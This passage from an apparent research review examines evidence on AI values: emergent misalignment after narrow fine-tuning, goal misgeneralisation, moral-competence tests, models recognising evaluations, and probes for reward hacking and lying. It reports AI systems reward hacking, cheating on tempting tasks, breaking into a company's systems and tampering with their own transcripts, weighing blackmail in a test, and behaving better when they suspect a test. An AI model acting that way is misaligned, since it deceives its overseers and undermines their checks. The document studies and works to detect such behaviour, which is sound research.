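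Open-ended questions were also closer to the three advice datasets, so distance partly measured how much freedom a question gave the model. This did not explain the result for insecure code. Zhang and colleagues used much more of the information in the hidden states and, before fine-tuning began, could predict 20 to 50% of the variation in scores between individual questions. The scores therefore depend a good deal on the question, though their method doesn't show which of the question's properties are responsible.

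To test the effect of format, Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same. The code versions caused less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%. The researchers then computed misalignment directions using Soligo and colleagues' method. Each row of the table compares two fine-tuned versions of the same original model.

| Training datasets compared | Model | Average cosine similarity |
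|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | OLMo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | OLMo | −0.04 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular artistic tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular artistic tastes as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

The direction evidently depended more on format than on subject. In OLMo, removing the medical version's own direction reduced its share of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code version's direction from it instead raised that share to 15.28%.

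### Which findings conflict

Soligo et al. and Li et al. both found similar directions for advice datasets. Both use "transfer across models" to mean transfer between versions of one original model fine-tuned on different data. They disagree about how far the result extends, and the code datasets show that it doesn't hold for all harmful training data.

The conflict with the OpenAI study is harder to resolve, because Wang and colleagues found a feature that controlled misconduct after training on either code or advice. They used a different model and selected single features for their effect on misalignment. A difference of means instead includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of answers, possibly including whether they contain code.

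Two such directions can have a cosine similarity of 0 and still share a feature for misconduct. Suppose each direction has two components, the first for misconduct and the second for format. If the advice direction is (1, 1) and the code direction is (1, −1), their cosine similarity is 0, although misconduct contributes equally to both. If a hidden state in the advice-trained model is (1, 3), removing its component along the code direction gives (2, 2), which doubles the misconduct score. Li's surprising result in OLMo could therefore arise even if the two versions shared a misconduct feature. The result also comes from one pair of versions, and a comparison with removing random directions would show whether the effect was specific to the insecure-code direction.

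Li and colleagues also reject the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil persona. In four models trained on insecure code, harmfulness fell with distance (average correlation −0.75). When a prompt told the original models to be evil, the correlation with the same distances averaged −0.08, but ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. This is good evidence against a complete and uniform switch. Wang and colleagues make the weaker claim that training amplifies persona features, which could be more active on prompts that resemble the training data.

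The similarity between training and evaluation prompts cannot fully explain why narrow fine-tuning causes broad misalignment. Betley et al. fine-tuned one model to write insecure code and a control model to write secure code in response to the same requests. The evaluation questions were therefore equally similar to both models' training prompts, yet the control showed no misalignment. Similarity may explain which prompts elicit a learned behavior, but something else must explain why training on insecure code leads a model to recommend violence.

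### Uneven spread

Domingues and colleagues tested the prediction that all kinds of misconduct rise together. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours with questions from outside each dataset's subject. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible rate), the average increase ranged from 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B, which had also lost some of its general ability.

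In Gemma 4 31B, deception rose by 0.425, while none of the other seven behaviours rose by more than 0.07. The scale exaggerates this contrast. Models already behaved deceptively in 46 to 70% of cases before fine-tuning, so an increase of 0.425 is a rise of about 13 to 23 percentage points. Still, a single value feature would have to affect behaviours very unequally to produce this result.

Across all the fine-tuned versions, the misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions accounted for about 60% of the variation in the eight behaviours. But in 68% of pairs of versions with identical misalignment rates, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Some of these differences may arise because the models' safeguards suppress one kind of misconduct more than another. The behaviours seem to reflect a partly shared set of features more than a single scale, though behavioural scores alone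 cannot show how many features there are.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the original effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. This timing complicates the argument that the broad solution is easier, because in the example with g the shared feature would change from the first step.

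Some of the spread of misalignment may not come from bad values in the training data. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions, even the highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated answers caused more. One possible reason is that further training partly overwrites a model's earlier safety training.

### Narrow training in good conduct

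If harmful habits spread through a shared feature, good ones might too. Wang and colleagues further trained the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Such quick recoveries need careful controls. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples also seemed to undo misalignment almost at once, but the result was largely due to differences in answer length.

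In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a small Mistral model that they had trained only to be helpful. More than 90% of its responses to a set of harmful requests were unsafe. They wrote four constitutions (sets of principles for an assistant) based on consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics and subordination to humans. A larger model used each constitution to criticise and revise answers to harmful requests, and the researchers trained the Mistral model on the revised answers.

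Researchers fine-tuned each narrow version of the model on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safety examples about a single topic, either harassment or illegal acts. Every version also became safer in other areas, including areas the researchers had filtered out of the training data. Even the least successful version's rate of harmful responses was about 56 percentage points lower than the original model's.

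A general value feature would explain this improvement, but so would a general tendency to refuse. Requests for help with harassment, weapons and misinformation are also similar in form, so a model that learns to refuse one kind could refuse the others because of that similarity alone. To look for something more specific, the researchers asked whether the models would make each of 360 statements, such as that one should follow moral rules regardless of the consequences.

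Consequentialist training made the model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and deontological training did the opposite. A single scale from bad to good would not produce these opposite shifts. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that narrow training evoked distinct ethical personas instead of a generic good assistant. In steering, by contrast, Xu and Sun's Kantian and utilitarian vectors had almost interchangeable effects.

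The evidence was weaker for the other two constitutions. The original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics. The researchers also scored each model by ranking its agreement with its own theory against its agreement with the other theories, and against the other models' agreement with that theory. Scores could range from 2 to 8. The narrow consequentialist, deontological and virtue models scored 7, 8 and 8, but the subordinate model scored 5, the average for random rankings.

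The questionnaire looks quite unlike a request for help with harassment, so similar prompts are a less plausible explanation for these shifts than for the drop in harmful responses. However, the revised training answers may have given reasons in the language of each theory, and the models could have learned to favour that language without acquiring a whole character. A stronger test would train models on answers without explicit moral reasoning, then give them practical choices on which the theories disagree.

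## What behaviour alone can show

Del Pinal's narrowly trained models gave safer answers in areas their training had not covered, but either a moral character or a general habit of refusing could explain this. In any model that behaves well, different internal causes could produce the same answers, so collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't help to tell the causes apart.

### A thousand passes and one new test

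A model that has been honest whenever its developers tested it may be honest in general. Its honesty may instead be local, meaning that it is honest only in the kinds of setting they tested, perhaps because training rewarded honesty only there. Suppose each of these hypotheses starts with a probability of 50%.

The model now passes 1,000 more tests of the familiar kind. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, each pass multiplies the odds of general versus local honesty by the ratio of how likely the pass was under each hypothesis. Every pass was equally likely under both, so each ratio is 1 and the probability of general honesty stays at 50%.

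Then the model passes one test in a new kind of setting. If its honesty is general, the chance of this was 90%. If its honesty is local, the chance was 30%. The probability of general honesty becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%

A failure would have lowered it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35), or 12.5%. Either way, one test where the hypotheses predict different results gives more evidence about which is right than a thousand where their predictions match.

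### An agent that collected keys

Simple games provide the clearest cases of good behaviour with the wrong cause. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which required a key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was always useful. When tested with more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it did not need.

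In a game with three keys and ten boxes, an agent trying to open boxes and an agent trying to collect keys would both pick up all three keys, and watching more such games would not help tell them apart. If there were ten keys and three boxes, the agent trying to open boxes could stop after three keys, while the other would keep collecting.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes it from a loss of ability, because the agent may still avoid obstacles well while heading for the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines it for any system that learns. It occurs when the system could achieve the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour fits a different goal instead.

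*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of game level, those where the intended goal and a proxy for it require the same behaviour and those where they require different behaviour. In two games about finding cheese, every training method produced agents that scored highly on the first kind. On the second kind, some agents scored badly on the intended goal, and these agents tended to score well on the proxy, although the researchers had never rewarded them for it.

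Even a revealing failure leaves some doubt about its cause. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that nobody could yet show conclusively that such systems had learned a particular proxy goal. The agent that collected surplus keys was not pursuing only open boxes, but it may have valued keys or may have picked up whatever useful-looking object was nearest.

### Moral answers and moral competence

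Language models can also pass a test because they were trained on it or on many like it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people who had no training in ethics, and the models generally did better on scenarios from published datasets. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that GPT-4o scored significantly higher than the human participants on four of five aspects of moral competence.

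The second experiment used new scenarios that mixed the morally relevant facts with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded language. Several models now did significantly worse than people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became much worse at picking out the relevant facts. The published scenarios may have made the task easier by mentioning little except the relevant facts. Because the new scenarios were unfamiliar and also contained irrelevant facts, the comparison doesn't show how much of the earlier success came from memory.

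Those models are now old, and two later papers are more favourable. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that open-ended questions did not draw out everything the models could contribute. When the models instead wrote marking schemes for moral cases, they included 83–89% of the considerations in schemes written by people. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models on 1,000 scenarios and altered versions of them. The alterations changed how many relevant features the models listed, but the paper's overall assessment is optimistic.

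A model can list the right considerations without basing its verdict on them. In 2026, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing whether it does. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of one co-author's university, they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model that only imitates moral reasoning could therefore perform well without being competent. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, according to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026).

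Researchers have proposed several kinds of test. One uses scenarios that a model is unlikely to have encountered, and in which guessing what the questioner wants to hear won't work. In one example, artificial insemination makes a man both the father and the half-brother of a child. A model that relied on similar-looking text might condemn the arrangement as incest. Another test checks whether the model's verdict on a scenario stays the same when the wording and question format change.

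A third test changes one detail of a case at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Suppose a test makes four changes that should alter the verdict and four that shouldn't. A model that never changes its verdict gets four out of eight, and so does one that changes it every time. Only a model that responds to the relevant details gets all eight. Haas and colleagues also call for culture-specific tests, because moral norms differ between cultures.

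All of these tests measure behaviour. They improve on ordinary moral quizzes by using questions that a competent model and an imitator should answer differently. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, doesn't think current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

Tests of a model's values need to vary the format of the questions. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. Small changes to the labels of the two options changed the conclusions about which lives the models favoured. A researcher who used only one set of labels could have mistaken a consistent preference caused by the labels for a moral value.

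### Tests that the model recognises

Varying the questions helps less if a model can detect that they are test questions. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, but they may also represent it as a test without writing that down. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for these unwritten representations in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

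They trained two copies of the model together. One turns a hidden state h into a short text, and the other uses only that text to produce an estimate ĥ of the original hidden state. Training reduces the squared distance between them,

‖h − ĥ‖²

so the text has to carry information about the hidden state. In the finished systems, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in hidden states. Nothing in this formula requires the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalised large departures from that style of output.

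In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Claude did not blackmail the engineer and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the text decoded from its hidden states included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, the researchers decoded hidden states into text at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 texts referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Claude never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations that users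 had agreed to share.

The comparison with ordinary conversations matters because checking 50 tokens per transcript gives the method 50 chances to make an error. If it wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), and if it wrongly flagged one in a hundred, it would flag about 39%. For a further comparison, the researchers checked 50 internal coding sessions and flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

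Two experiments support the interpretation. Steering Claude towards a direction associated with being tested raised the rate of flagged transcripts on all six evaluations the researchers tried, and steering away from it lowered the rate. They also had Claude rewrite test prompts to look more like real use, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone puzzling over a laboratory result. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

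The decoded texts often mention things that aren't in the transcript, so the researchers give more weight to themes that recur across several tokens. The rates are also not probabilities of belief. On the blackmail test, Claude mentioned a test in its written reasoning in more transcripts than the method flagged, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the short passage where it did so.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently. It can recognise a programming benchmark and still write the same code it would have written anyway. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), a researcher writing as peralice gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34%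 to 7%, while the rate for Fable 5.1 went from 57% to 53%.

The result is tentative because it comes from one task, and the added line may have worked as a hint to behave well. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on only about 10% of attempts across peralice's wider set of tempting tasks, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. It did cheat on a flawed task that nobody had designed as a temptation. Peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak grading about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 is mainly better at avoiding the obvious traps.

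A pass is weaker evidence of general honesty if the model may have recognised the test. Suppose that a locally honest model has a 50% chance of recognising the new setting as a test, and that it passes 90% of the tests it recognises and 30% of the others. Its overall chance of passing is then 60%, so a pass raises the probability of general honesty from 50% to 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)), instead of the 75% calculated earlier.

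### When conduct is enough

Behaviour can still be strong evidence if the tests are varied enough. Suppose a model passes three independent tests in new settings, and each pass is 90% likely if the model is generally honest and 30% likely if it isn't. Together the passes multiply the odds of general honesty by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises its probability from 50% to 96%. But it is difficult to make tests independent. Five versions of the blackmail scenario with different names are much closer to one test than to five, because a model that passes the first will probably pass the rest whether or not it is generally honest.

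An adversarial search, in which testers look for the settings most likely to make the model fail, provides more evidence per test. Suppose a locally honest model had a 5% chance of passing such a search and a generally honest one had a 90% chance. Passing would then raise the probability that the model is generally honest from 50% to about 95%.

For many purposes, the cause of good conduct doesn't matter. If a model will be used only in settings like those tested, 1,000 passes without a failure are strong evidence that it rarely fails, because a model that failed 0.3% of the time would have only a 5% chance of producing such a record. Someone who can check every answer needs even less information about the cause. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports such a case in a small model. Reward hacking means earning a task's reward through a shortcut, such as exploiting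 a faulty test, instead of doing the task. Most of the model's shortcuts were crude and visible in its output. Subtle shortcuts, where a probe would have helped most, almost never appeared during training.

Records of a model's behaviour can also be incomplete. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Some of the models involved tried to tamper with their own transcripts, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026).

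### A signal of reward hacking

Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, looked for a sign of reward hacking that doesn't depend on the model's self-reports. It tested three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts. The examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions, so the figures cover more than deliberate sabotage of a grader.

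The signal is a direction computed as a difference of means from simple artificial examples of code. To find out what it responds to, the researchers searched internet text for passages that scored highly along it. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another about a system that cheated at turning aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the images. The direction therefore responds to something that computer code and ordinary prose have in common.

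Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the agents' written reasoning. But the internet passages used for training only describe cheating. A probe that detected cheating as a topic could give a high score whenever a model reasoned about a grader, even if the model decided not to exploit the grader. To tell whether a probe detects the topic or the act, researchers would need to compare models that exploit a flaw with models that notice the same flaw and don't exploit it.

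*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* suggests that the distinction matters when agents move to new environments. The study fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking, then used them as agents for simulated household tasks and online shopping. The tendency to cheat could carry over, especially where the environment offered a flawed reward to exploit. But a high internal score for reward hacking didn't necessarily mean that the agent was about to cheat. The score seems to indicate a disposition that transfers between environments, while the agent's next action also depends on what the environment allows.

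### Combining behaviour, hidden states and interventions

Internal evidence is most useful when several explanations fit the same behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a software tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. It might have been concealing the tool's result or relying on its own calculation.

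The decoded hidden states suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, which is weak evidence of a plan to deceive. Separately, tracing how much each internal feature contributed to the output also showed that the earlier calculation influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The behaviour alone would have fitted either account.

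In another experiment, a user asked Claude for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but text decoded from its hidden states did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" there, converted both versions back into hidden states, and steered Claude with the difference. Odd answers became much more common, and steering with a random vector had less effect. Claude's behaviour showed that the formula mattered. The decoded text suggested how Claude represented the formula, and the steering showed that changing this representation changed the answer.

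Hidden states can also help explain behaviour that is already visible. Anthropic trained a small model to exploit the supposed biases of the system that scored its answers, which led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Automated investigators with access to decoded hidden states identified the habits' common cause in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without that access. They did not find significantly more of the habits themselves than investigators without it.

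The same denial of a hidden goal can be a lie from one model and honest from another. To tell them apart, researchers can use a probe for statements a model knows are false, once the probe has passed the usual controls. Suppose it catches half of all lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest replies, roughly matching the best FIBS results on most hidden goals. A flag is then much stronger evidence of lying than the absence of a flag is of honesty, because a flag multiplies the odds of a lie by 25 (0.50 / 0.02) and its absence multiplies the odds of honesty by less than 2 (0.98 / 0.50).

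The table sets out what the two hypotheses predict if a locally honest model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

| Evidence | General honesty | Local honesty |
|---|---|---|
| More tests of a familiar kind | Honest | Honest |
| Realistic settings with no sign of a test | Honest | Often dishonest |
| A falsehood probe on answers that nobody can check | Few flags | More flags |
| Steering that makes a test seem like real use | Honest | Often dishonest |

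Realistic settings and steering are useful together. If each gives an honest result with a probability of 90% under general honesty and 30% under local honesty, and the results are independent, two honest results raise the probability of general honesty from 50% to 90%. The steering result counts only if steering reduced the model's recognition of the test, which needs a separate measurement. Decoding the model's hidden states can provide that measurement. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude away from recognising tests, the decoded text mentioned testing less often.

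A model's honesty may also depend on something other than whether it is being tested. The model organism that promoted Bird Labs did so only to enterprise customers, so even a realistic test would have missed this if the simulated user had been on the free tier. To find that kind of dependence, researchers would also have to vary the type of customer.
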